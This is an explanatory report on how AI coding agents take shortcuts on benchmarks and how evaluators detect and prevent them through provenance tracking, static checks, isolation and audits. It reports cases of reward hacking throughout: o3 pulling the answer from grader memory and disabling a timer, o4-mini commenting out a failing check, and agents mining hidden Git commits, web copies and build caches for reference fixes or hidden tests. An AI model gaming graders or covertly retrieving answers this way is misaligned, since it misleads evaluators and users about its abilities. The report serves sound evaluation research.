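# Detecting and preventing shortcuts in AI coding benchmarks: provenance tracking, static rule checks and post-hoc audits

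## What does a coding benchmark measure, and what counts as a shortcut?

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks with an automatic method for scoring the answers. AI developers use benchmarks to compare their models, and customers and governments read the scores as evidence of what a model can do in real work. Most systems tested are now coding agents, which are language models that open files, run commands and revise their work over many steps. The software around the agent, called the harness, gives it the task, tools and a working environment, and collects its submission. The grader then tests or times the submission and computes the score. The log of the agent's messages, commands and results during one run is called its trajectory.

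A coding benchmark is meant to measure a skill, such as finding and repairing a bug, but its grader can check only the final code. A shortcut is a way to earn the score without the skill. The shortcuts available to an agent depend on how the grader calculates the score.

### Scoring a repair

Repair benchmarks draw their tasks from the history of real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, introduced the format. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 open-source Python projects and kept 2,294 that had resolved a reported issue and came with new or changed tests. Every task therefore has a known answer, the fix that a human developer wrote. This is the reference solution. A typical run has five steps:

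1. The harness builds a container, an isolated environment with all the software the project needs, and places in it the code as it stood just before the fix.
2. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code, but not the tests.
3. The agent edits the code, and the harness extracts the edits as a patch, a file that lists the lines added and removed.
4. The grader applies the patch to a clean copy of the code and runs two groups of tests. One group failed before the human fix and passed after it. The other passed both times and guards against damage to the rest of the program.
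5. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved.

The clean copy in step 4 is already a defense against shortcuts. In *TensorBench* (2026), for example, the harness copies only the code changes into a fresh container, so the tests run without anything else the agent altered in its own container.

### Scoring a speedup

Speed benchmarks start from code that already works. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a complete codebase and a slow workload, which is a script that exercises some part of the code. The grader applies the agent's patch and runs the project's tests. If they pass, it times the workload. The speedup is the old run time divided by the new one, so a workload that drops from 10 seconds to 2 has a speedup of 5. The score is the agent's speedup divided by the one a human expert achieved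 on the same task. If the expert achieved a speedup of 5, an agent that achieves 1.2 scores 1.2/5 = 0.24. A patch that breaks the tests gets the same score as unchanged code, in this case 1/5 = 0.20.

Unlike a pass/fail result, a speedup has no natural ceiling, so a successful shortcut can produce an enormous one. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PERFOPT-Bench*, saw this in their first round of testing, when a few agents reported speedups far above any that later survived checking. In one representative case, the agent had worked out how the benchmark's validation procedure exercised the program and fitted the code to it.

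Speed scores are also noisy. Chen, Sun and colleagues reran the reference solutions of three speed benchmarks on four types of cloud machine (*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, 2026). In every rerun, 411 of 498 solutions in SWE-fficiency, 39 of 102 in GSO and only 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf met their benchmark's own standard for a valid speedup. The median reference solution in SWE-Perf changed the run time by 0.03%. A small gain on such a task may be due to chance, with no shortcut involved.

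### Contamination, retrieval and weak tests

A repair score can overstate an agent's skill for several reasons, and people often use the word "contamination" for more than one of them.

Training-time contamination means that the task or its solution was in the model's training data. Public projects are common training material, so the risk is high for any benchmark that draws on them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a test of three models from different companies on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had screened. A fourth model prompted each of the three for up to 15 turns to elicit memorized material. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their reference solutions. Gemini 3 Flash output details of the human fix word for word when given only a task's identification number.

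In run-time retrieval, the agent finds the solution while it works, perhaps on the web or in a newer version of the project. This can happen even when the benchmark appeared after the model's release, as CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out. *GameLogicBench* (2026) compared runs with and without network access on tasks from existing code repositories, and four agent configurations all solved more tasks with access. Some of that gain could come from reading documentation, which is legitimate, so the gap alone does not measure how much the agents copied.

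Retrieval and memorization call for different evidence, because retrieval leaves commands in the trajectory, while a memorized answer can appear with no visible source. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) adds a third possibility, that the harness put the answer in the prompt, in which case the agent can benefit without doing anything unusual.

Weak tests are a separate problem, because an agent can make an honest attempt and still get credit for a wrong patch. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a bug in a mathematics library that wrongly rejected certain points for having imaginary coordinates. The human developer corrected the check, but an agent's patch skipped it in the setting where the bug appeared, so the library accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. The tests didn't include such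 a point. Wang and colleagues estimate that such errors raised the reported success rate by 6.2 percentage points across the three tools they studied.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher estimate of the problem. It used language models to write stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.78%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve, and they found serious flaws in the tests or task description of 59.4% of them, including tests that required a function name the issue never mentioned. An accurate score would have to account for both kinds of error, which have little to do with cheating.

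### From reward hacking to a classification

In 2025, evaluators began seriously studying shortcuts that looked deliberate. The best-known early account is *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. o3's code searched the running grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed for comparison, and returned it. The code also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish. The kernel therefore gave the right output and seemed to take almost no time.

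METR found reward hacking, its term for gaining a score through such shortcuts, in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and occurred in every run of one task there. METR suggests that the agent's access to the full scoring code on RE-Bench may explain the difference, though those tasks may also have been harder and the agent's tools differed. Adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference on the one task where METR tried it. The counts are probably too low, because each of METR's two methods of finding suspicious runs missed cases that the other caught.

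Later that year CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched its past evaluations and sorted the cheating it found into two categories. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, calls the first solution contamination, in which the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. This category covers information retrieved at run time, not training data. The second is grader gaming, in which the agent exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to score well without doing the intended task. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 downloaded newer versions of the code it was supposed to repair, which is solution contamination. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini got past a failing check by commenting it out, which is grader gaming.

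Solution contamination led to a successful answer in 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs, and grader gaming did so in 0.2%. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark, the rate for grader gaming was 4.8%. Hamin and Edelman present all of these figures as lower bounds, and the models they come from are now more than a year old. METR's kernel fits both categories because it took the answer from the grader and also disabled the timer. The classification therefore works better for describing actions than for sorting whole runs.

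### Why neither intent nor rule-breaking is needed

A shortcut distorts a benchmark score whether or not the agent was dishonest. If the agent reached the answer by a route the evaluator did not intend, the result no longer predicts how it will do on problems where that route is closed. It also puts agents that kept to the spirit of the task at a disadvantage. CAISI's *Background* to its findings sets aside both whether the agent broke an explicit rule and whether it understood what the evaluator wanted. Some of METR's evidence does suggest dishonesty. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the kernel task matched the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. That matters a good deal for anyone deciding whether to trust the model, but it makes no difference to the score.

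Most of the actions involved are ordinary engineering, such as searching the web, calling libraries that other people wrote and caching results (storing them for reuse). Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, argue that such actions can comply fully with the rules and still invalidate a measurement. They ask for evidence that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it, and that the score overstated the skill in question as a result. An answer file that the agent never opened does not invalidate the score. In one of their cases, the task is to construct a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The best known design is public. The agent wrote it out with no sign of searching for a design of its own, and the grader gave it full marks. The run shows that the agent can supply a good sorting network, but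 it is poor evidence that the agent can discover one.

Shortcuts are hard to distinguish from legitimate optimizations in speed benchmarks, because good engineers do adapt code to the data they expect. Ma and colleagues allow a patch to choose its method by the size or type of the input, since human experts do the same, but they reject one that checks whether a timer is running. Cui and colleagues would count a gain only if it persists when equivalent data replaces the benchmark's data. They concede that tuning for one fixed workload can be sound engineering, and that designers have to decide whether to measure that or gains that carry over to equivalent data. That seems right, and it means that some disputes about shortcuts are about what the benchmark was meant to measure.

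### One task, four submissions

Suppose, for example, that a benchmark asks agents to make a sorting function faster. The existing function takes 4 seconds to sort a list of a million numbers. The designers want to know whether an agent can devise a better algorithm, so the instructions forbid calls to any ready-made sorting routine. The grader checks the output on several hidden lists, then runs the function ten times on one long list and averages the times. A human expert's reference solution takes 0.8 seconds, a fivefold speedup.

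In the **honest submission**, the agent measures where the code spends its time and writes a radix sort, which orders numbers digit by digit instead of comparing them with one another. It takes 1 second, a fourfold speedup. No control should flag this submission, but a comparison with the expert's code might, because radix sorts tend to look alike.

**The copied submission.** The agent finds the expert's version in a later revision of the project that the harness left in the container, renames the variables and submits it for a speedup of 5. The code is correct, fast and free of forbidden calls, so the tests, the timer and a check of the code against the rules don't reveal the copying. The trajectory does contain the command that opened the later revision, and deleting that revision beforehand would have prevented the agent from copying it. Neither inspecting the trajectory nor deleting the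 revision would help if the model had memorized the expert's code in training. Finding out how fast a sort the agent would have written unaided would require running it again without the file.

**The forbidden library.** The agent calls the programming language's built-in sort, which takes 0.2 seconds, a 20-fold speedup. A simple program can detect the call by reading the submission, at least when it appears under its usual name. In a benchmark scored only on correctness and speed, this would be the best of the four entries.

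In the **stored result** shortcut, the agent keeps the slow algorithm but saves each sorted list and returns the saved copy when the same input comes back. The first timed run takes 4 seconds and the other nine take almost no time, so the average is about 0.4 seconds. That gives a speedup of about 10, although the function sorts no faster than before. A grader that used a new list for every run would remove the gain. An auditor who looked at the ten individual times would notice one slow run and nine nearly instant ones.

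Ranked by score, the honest submission comes last.

### Four kinds of control

Provenance tracking records where a solution and the information behind it came from, or reconstructs this afterwards. A static rule check reads the submitted code without running it and looks for anything the rules forbid, such as the call to the built-in sort. Isolation keeps reference solutions and the grader out of the agent's reach. For this reason, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* commits the center to running its coding evaluations fully offline. A post-hoc audit examines finished runs for signs of a shortcut, often with a language model reading them first. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which several models score each run against a list of known tricks and have the reference solution for comparison.

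## How do agents obtain reference solutions during a run?

When a benchmark draws on real bugs, agents may be able to retrieve the reference solutions during a run because those solutions existed before the tasks did. As Epoch AI notes, the pull requests behind SWE-bench Verified had all been merged (accepted into the project's code), so each fix remains in the project's public history. OpenAI notes that SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, also takes its tasks from past changes to existing repositories. On either benchmark, an agent that can reach a later version of the project can look up the fix.

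### Where agents find the answer

Most of these projects keep their history in Git, which saves each version of the code as a snapshot called a commit. Branches and tags are named pointers to particular commits. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, explains why resetting a project to an old commit does not remove the newer ones. Moving or deleting a pointer only changes which commits Git can reach by following links. Commits it can't reach stay in storage until a cleanup deletes them, and by default the cleanup keeps recent ones. If designers copy a whole project and reset it to the version before the fix, the fix is still in the folder they give the agent.

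The agent can then list the later commits, pick the one whose message matches the issue and read the change. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Composer 2.5, a coding model made by Cursor, found and read such a commit, then had Git apply it directly to the code.

The merged fix is usually on a code-hosting site as well. In another of Jain's examples, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 asked GitHub for the list of files in a merged pull request, and the response also contained the changes to each file. On a benchmark run by the software company Superconductor, agents searched GitHub's issues and pull requests for the one that held the reference solution.

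Agents can sometimes find the benchmark itself online. One agent in Cursor's runs found a mirror of SWE-bench that displayed the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the exact error message they checked for.

Cutting off the network and cleaning the history still leaves other copies of the code on the disk. Building or installing a Python project can copy its source files into other folders, and package managers keep archives of what they download. If the designers remove a feature from the main folder and ask the agent to write it, one of those copies may still contain it. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) saw models recover code from build folders, duplicate source folders, package archives and the cache of the package manager Conda. One agent copied the target code from a duplicate folder and repaired the resulting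 import errors, so it did some programming but skipped the part the task was meant to test.

An agent can suspect that a fix exists without remembering it. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data files. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container, but couldn't because that copy was newer than the fix. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem and started looking for the solution.

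### The leak in SWE-bench and its successors

In 2025 Jacob Kahn reported on SWE-bench's public issue tracker that agents could read future commits during a run. The maintainers had believed that their existing code hid the later history, but it was incomplete. Based on only a quick search of existing runs, they said that only recent models had used the leak, and in a small share of tasks. According to Jain, they then removed the later history from the benchmark's images (the packaged environments from which a harness creates containers) and did more cleanup in early 2026.

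The leak remained in old images that people had already downloaded. IQuestLab first reported that its open-source model IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the lab had used outdated images that let the model read future commits. The model scored 76.2% when it was re-evaluated in the official environment, solving 26 fewer of the 500 tasks.

SWE-Bench Pro had the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, a nonprofit, not the government's CAISI), explains that the original setup reset each repository to the right commit but kept the later history. Agents could also search the web for the repaired code. CAIS moved the history to a hidden folder until scoring and blocked GitHub's addresses, but warned that other copies of the benchmark might still be vulnerable. Its own version may be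 too, since an agent that searched the whole disk could find the hidden folder.

These shortcuts can have a large effect on scores. Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) cites a gap of 21.48 percentage points between GLM-5.2's scores with and without controls against them. Even evaluators who know about the problem can leak solutions themselves. Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself* reports that DataCurve, a startup that sells coding data, caught Claude Opus reading merged fixes in a container's history. DataCurve then had to retract scores from its own benchmark, DeepSWE, because its testers had leaked the answer to a model in the same way.

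### How much retrieval adds to a score

In 2026 Cursor tried to measure the problem on SWE-Bench Pro by having an auditor agent read 731 trajectories of Opus 4.8 Max (Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting). The auditor saw the issue and the full trajectory, but not whether the run had passed, so the result could not bias its verdict.

In 57% of the trajectories, the agent found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history. In 63% of the runs that passed, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. All these figures depend on one automated auditor's judgment, and Jain reports no comparison with human reviewers.

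In the second part of the study, which does not depend on the auditor, Cursor reran the benchmark in a strict harness. The harness replaced the repository's history with a single commit and blocked the network except for downloads from approved package registries. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The 14.1-point fall for Opus 4.8 Max is much smaller than the share of its passing runs that had retrieved the fix, so the model could evidently solve many of those tasks without it. This makes the original score harder to correct.

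Cursor also tested a wider range of models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The table shows some of the results, with each model's effort setting in parentheses.

| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.8 (high) | 83.09% | 79.26% | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
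| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 75.30% | 74.20% | 1.1 |

The leak was large enough to change the ranking. Composer 2.5 scored almost three points higher than Opus 4.6 in the standard harness but more than four points lower in the strict one.

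Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models hack far more often. The Opus results fit that conclusion, but effort also seems to matter. Opus 4.8 lost 8 to 9 points at its two highest effort settings and only 4 to 5 at the others. OpenAI's GPT models generally lost fewer points, and GPT-5.5 lost slightly fewer than GPT-5.4 at the same settings. The trend may therefore apply more to particular developers' models than to new models in general.

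The gaps are an imperfect measure of copying, as in the *GameLogicBench* comparison, because the strict harness blocks documentation as well as answers. Jain adds that the gap sizes and the number of attempts depended on the prompts, and that attempts increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own benchmark, which uses non-public code, but Jain reports that Cursor's own model had the largest gap on SWE-Bench Pro.

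### When training rewards retrieval

The same leaks can occur in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat actions from attempts that were rewarded for success. Zhang and colleagues trained models in several environments at once, including CodeWorld, where the agent must add a feature to an existing program. It received a reward of 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise. In one early run, models exploited exposed copies of the reference solution in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward.

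The training method shows why this matters. The model attempts each task eight times, and the method compares each attempt with the other seven. If *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (the average reward of the other attempts).

A positive advantage makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely, including its search commands, and a negative advantage makes it less likely. If one attempt copies the answer and passes while seven honest attempts fail, the copying attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each honest attempt has 0 − 1/7, or about −0.14. The update therefore makes the model more likely to search for the answer and less likely to work honestly.

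If the task is easy and all eight attempts pass, every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0, so copying gains nothing over honest work. A leak in training should therefore encourage retrieval most on tasks that the model can rarely solve by itself. CodeWorld had many such tasks, with 82.66% unsolved after eight attempts in the initial screening.

Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified, including the Git history that exposed fixes, the build files and the duplicate source folders.

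### Searching where there is nothing to find

A model may still look for a leak after it has been removed. Gui tested this on 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The tasks came from a private collection and did not overlap with the public benchmarks. Gui blocked the network, removed future commits, deleted the leftover Git objects and installed few other packages. The agents had read-only access to files. Eight models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, attempted each task three times, and Claude Opus 4.8 served as a baseline.

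Gui sorts the searches into three levels of severity:

1. **Future mining** means looking for the fix in later commits that Git can still reach, or asking the project's website for it.
2. **Hidden recovery** means searching Git's internal storage for commits that no pointer leads to.
3. An **out-of-repository scan** extends the search to the rest of the disk, for example to find another copy of the source code or the hidden tests. Probing the limits of the sandbox also belongs here.

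Gui treats ordinary browsing of the history as honest work, and also code that the model remembers from training.

Nearly every model searched for the answer, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. The only two tasks on which no model searched were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and making a small addition to a description of an image format. More models tended to search on harder tasks, but the models differed a great deal. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash behaved suspiciously on nine of the last ten tasks, and Kimi K2.7 Code on one, where it only queried installed packages. That task was to repair a build failure, and Gui accepts that such queries were probably ordinary engineering.

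During one of the Linux tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote that benchmarks often copy a repository at an old commit and that the fix might still be present. It then searched for unlinked commits, tried the network and looked for a second copy of the source code. When all of this failed, it made its own plan.

Gui's tables combine the three runs, so they show which models searched on which tasks but not how often. Some of the behavior at the most severe level is also ambiguous. Listing the installed software libraries could be part of a search for the answer or a normal step in understanding a program.

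### Is the habit learned in training?

Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in reinforcement-learning environments that leaked the answer, and that it is not a sign of intelligence. Gui did not train any models to test this, so the claim rests on how well it explains the behavior compared with other explanations.

Training plausibly teaches models to search for reference solutions, since Zhang and colleagues caught models earning rewards this way during training. The advantage formula also predicts Gui's finding that models search more on harder tasks. But a model that searched only because it was stuck would produce the same pattern, whatever its training had rewarded.

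A learned habit should also persist when it no longer works. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tested three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual in containers with no future commits. A panel of three language models judged the trajectories. With network access, 60.7% to 90.1% of trajectories contained an attempted shortcut, depending on the model tested. Without it, the range was 58.7% to 91.0%, although far fewer attempts succeeded. This supports Gui, but Ludwig and colleagues count writing a fix from memory as a shortcut, and blocking the network cannot prevent that.

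The results of their other experiment are harder to explain by a fixed habit. They told the models to build the solution independently, without using later versions of the code, memorized fixes or local caches. Attempts fell to between 9.4% and 14.2%. With this instruction and the network on, the models scored about the same as they had with the network off and no such instruction. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 76.9% in both cases, compared with 89.6% when it could search freely. Much of the searching may therefore happen because the models' instructions never say the existing fix is off limits. This result doesn't rule out Gui's explanation, because a model can learn a default in training and still drop it when told to. When METR told o3 not to cheat, it made almost no difference on one task, which suggests that such instructions don't always work.

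Models may have learned part of this behavior from what programmers write, since programmers often check whether a newer version has fixed a bug. That would explain why an agent sends a request to the project's website, but it doesn't explain well why one recovers unlinked commits or searches for hidden tests.

A capable model might also work out the strategy for itself. The DeepSeek trajectory and the jq case both read like chains of inference about how people build benchmarks. Jain's finding that Opus 4.8 gained more from an open environment than Opus 4.6 fits this explanation, but it also fits a change in training. Gui points out that different models use similar sequences of commands, but this is weak evidence of similar training because Git offers a limited number of ways to look for a missing commit.

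Opus 4.8 is the most puzzling case. In Gui's sealed environment it did nothing suspicious apart from the package queries in the build task, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But at maximum effort, it looked up the fix on the web in 57% of Cursor's trajectories. It may search only when the answer is available, or the difference may come from the prompts, the effort setting or the tasks. A clean record in a sealed environment is therefore no evidence that a model won't look up an answer when it can.

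Leaky training is probably one cause of the more specialized searches, but none of these studies isolates its effect. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the leaks and one without, and compare how often each searched in an environment like Gui's.

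## How can the origin of a solution be established?

An agent may have retrieved a solution during the run, or the model may have reproduced it from training data. For both cases, provenance tracking has to establish whether the solution could have reached the model and whether the submitted code came from it. Strong evidence of exposure does not settle the second question, because a model can be trained on a solution and still produce its code independently.

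### Routes to the answer

The simplest evidence is the date a solution was published. If developers published a task's reference solution before a model's training data ended, the solution could be in that data. *BenchChecker* (2026) looks for the solution's code in a snapshot of the project from the model's training cutoff. It strips comments and documentation from the solution, finds the matching place in the snapshot, and compares the two with a code embedding model, which represents pieces of code with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. If every block of the solution has a close match in the snapshot, *BenchChecker* counts the task as contaminated. When the comparison is unclear, it puts the snapshot's code in place of the solution and runs the benchmark's tests.

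This result shows only that the fix was available, so "contaminated" is a strong word for it. The model's developer may have left the project out of the training data, and models don't retain everything they train on.

An agent can get a solution from its training, from retrieval during the run, or from a leak in the harness, such as a prompt that contains the answer. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues call these routes channels and audit all three in nine configurations of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. Each configuration pairs a benchmark with particular agents, and the benchmarks range from coding to customer service.

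A channel is open if the auditors confirmed a leak or if every condition for one is present. It is partial if the evidence supports some of the conditions, and closed only if complete evidence rules the leak out. Otherwise it is unknown. The rule is "fail-closed", meaning that a missing log never counts as proof that nothing leaked. The results of the 27 assessments follow.

| Channel | Open | Partial | Closed | Unknown |
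|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exposure in training | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval during the run | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Leak from the harness | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The "closed" column is empty partly because of gaps in record-keeping. All nine training assessments are partial because the auditors could not establish whether the material appeared before the models' training data ended. In eight of the nine, the tasks and solutions were public, and anyone could link the solutions to the tasks.

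Confirmed incidents were rarer. Yang and colleagues found them in four configurations, and all were leaks from the harness. Three affected the current versions of AssistantBench, SciCode and TAU-bench Airline, and one affected an older version of USACO, a set of programming-contest problems. The evidence was inconclusive for the leaderboard's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified.

The incident judgments were also the hardest to make. Two authors coded everything separately before resolving their disagreements. They initially agreed on 90 of 117 detailed judgments, but on only four of the nine about incidents.

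### Getting a model to recite the answer

A model's output can show that it has seen a particular answer. OpenAI first suspected that this had happened with SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. This shows knowledge of Django's release history, though not necessarily of the reference solution, and it let the model anticipate what the hidden tests would check.

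OpenAI then built the automated test that found memorized material in models from three companies. GPT-5 received each task's identification number, description, tests and reference solution, then questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to try to make them reveal details of the task. It could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the model's reply, and it adapted its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained, from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5's questions could give away the answer, a second judge checked the strong cases for hints, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

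Some published examples are more convincing than others. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function of a four-line change in the astronomy library Astropy and quoted the comment above the code word for word. But the fix deleted that comment, so the comment was also in the project's older public code, and the model may have memorized that code rather than the fix. Gemini's recitation from an identification number alone is harder to explain this way.

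OpenAI's test shows that all three models had seen some of the answers, but not how many, because OpenAI does not report how many tasks received each rating. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model produced a complete reference solution word for word.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, give a count for SWE-bench Verified based on expert judgement. Experts divided each issue into pieces and ordered them from general to specific. The model saw the task's ID and the first few pieces, then received more in each round. After every reply, the experts checked it for task details that the prompt had not yet revealed.

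For each model, they found clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks. In more than 18%, the model recalled lines of the fix or details of the tests. The 18% figure is better evidence of memorized solutions, because the 65% figure also includes weaker signs, such as naming the right file, which a model that knows Django well can sometimes guess from half an issue.

If a model can recite benchmark material, that is strong evidence that it was exposed to the material. A failed attempt is only weak evidence against exposure, because another prompt might have worked. Neither result shows whether the model needed its memory to solve the task.

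### What a matched control adds

Other researchers have tried to measure memorization by comparing a model's performance on different sets of tasks. The usual test gives the model an issue's text but no code, and asks it to name the files that the fix changed. Unless the issue mentions those files, a programmer who had never seen the project would mostly have to guess.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave this test to two versions of Claude Sonnet. Claude 3.5 named every changed file in 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. It did so for 12.2% of 500 issues from five other popular Python projects in the BeetleBox dataset, and for 12% of 50 tasks from September 2025 in SWE-rebench, a benchmark that adds new tasks over time. They conclude that the model had probably seen SWE-bench Verified in training.

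The gap is large, but these sets of tasks differ in more than exposure. Engineers chose the tasks in SWE-bench Verified partly because their issues were clear. Naming every file is also harder when fixes tend to change several files. On the easier measure of naming at least one correct file, Claude 3.5 scored 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 43% on BeetleBox, which reduces the gap from fivefold to less than twofold. When Prathifkumar and colleagues added a list of the project's files to the prompt, the model did slightly better on SWE-rebench's January 2025 tasks (87.2%) than on SWE-bench Verified (83.6%).

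A matched control removes some of these differences. Yang and colleagues paired each of 199 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a bug fix from the same project that was not in SWE-bench. The two fixes had to date from within a year of each other, the number of files they changed could differ by at most one, and the length of their issues could differ by at most 200 words. The researchers chose the pairs before seeing any of the models' answers. If a model does better on the benchmark task, the reason can't be that it knows one project better than another.

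They also dropped any pair in which either issue gave the answer away by naming a changed file outright, as about 32% of the benchmark issues and 29% of the controls did. They checked both issues so that the filter treated both sides alike. This removed 98 pairs. They dropped one more because both of its fixes addressed the same underlying issue, which left 100.

The model could name up to three files for each issue. Let *Y* be 1 if its answer was correct and 0 if not, with *b*ᵢ the benchmark task and *c*ᵢ the control in pair *i*. The gap is the average difference within pairs:

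Δ = (1/100) × Σ [*Y*(*b*ᵢ) − *Y*(*c*ᵢ)].

GPT-4.1 was right on 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the controls, a gap of 10 percentage points. The 95% interval, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −3 to +23. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a gap of 7 points, with an interval from −7 to +21.

The sample was too small to show that the benchmark is clean. The interval for GPT-4.1 includes zero, but it also includes a gap of 20 points, which would be a serious problem. If the gap had stayed at 10 points, about 170 independent pairs would have been enough to exclude zero. The actual pairs came from only ten projects, and pairs from the same project may resemble one another. When Yang and colleagues gave each project equal weight, the interval widened to between −12 and +33 points.

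The controls may also be contaminated, because they are public fixes that all predate GPT-4.1's training cutoff of June 1, 2024. If the model had memorized every benchmark task and every control, the expected gap would be zero, so the comparison can detect only the extra advantage of being in the benchmark. A clear gap would not have proved memorization either, because the benchmark's issues may still be better written than the controls in ways the matching did not measure.

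In a second test, the models received the issue and the path of one changed file, and had to reconstruct the important lines of the fix. An automatic scorer counted an answer as a success if it contained at least one distinctive line exactly as it appeared in the reference solution. Only 42 pairs had suitable lines on both sides, and the scorer found a match in 3 of 168 answers.

Two of the researchers also read a sample of the answers and identified five that reproduced the fix, two from DeepSeek and three from GPT-4.1. The scorer had caught only one of the five, and both of its matches for DeepSeek were false alarms. Yang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion from the scores. Without the manual check, they could easily have reported the scores as evidence that models rarely reproduce fixes.

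### Disguising a familiar project

Another approach keeps the task but disguises the code repository before an agent is given it. SchrodingerRepo, a system built by Chen and colleagues, rewords the issue, renames the project's files, functions and classes, changes the order of definitions within files, and rewrites the code around the bug without fixing it. `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translator between the agent and the real project converts the names in both directions. The researchers ran the tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that the program still worked and still had the bug.

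The table shows the share of tasks solved with and without the full disguise, and the change in the number of actions per task. Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage.

| Model and benchmark | Original | Disguised | Change in actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | +61.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | +76.2% |
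| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | +116.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 56.7% | 42.3% | +81.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-rebench, March 2026 | 17.3% | 17.3% | +8.2% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores, lowering those of the first three models by 6.0 to 7.4 points by itself, while rewording the issue had little effect. For the two models whose actions Chen and colleagues break down in detail, more than 80% of the additional actions went into exploring the project. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to submit the same patch.

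The disguise did not lower GPT-5.4-mini's score on the 110 tasks in the last row of the table, which are newer than the model. This answers the objection that the changed names could themselves lower scores, because names carry information. Any programmer can infer something about the purpose of a class called `QuerySet`, and `LedgerSuite` may mislead even a model that has never seen Django.

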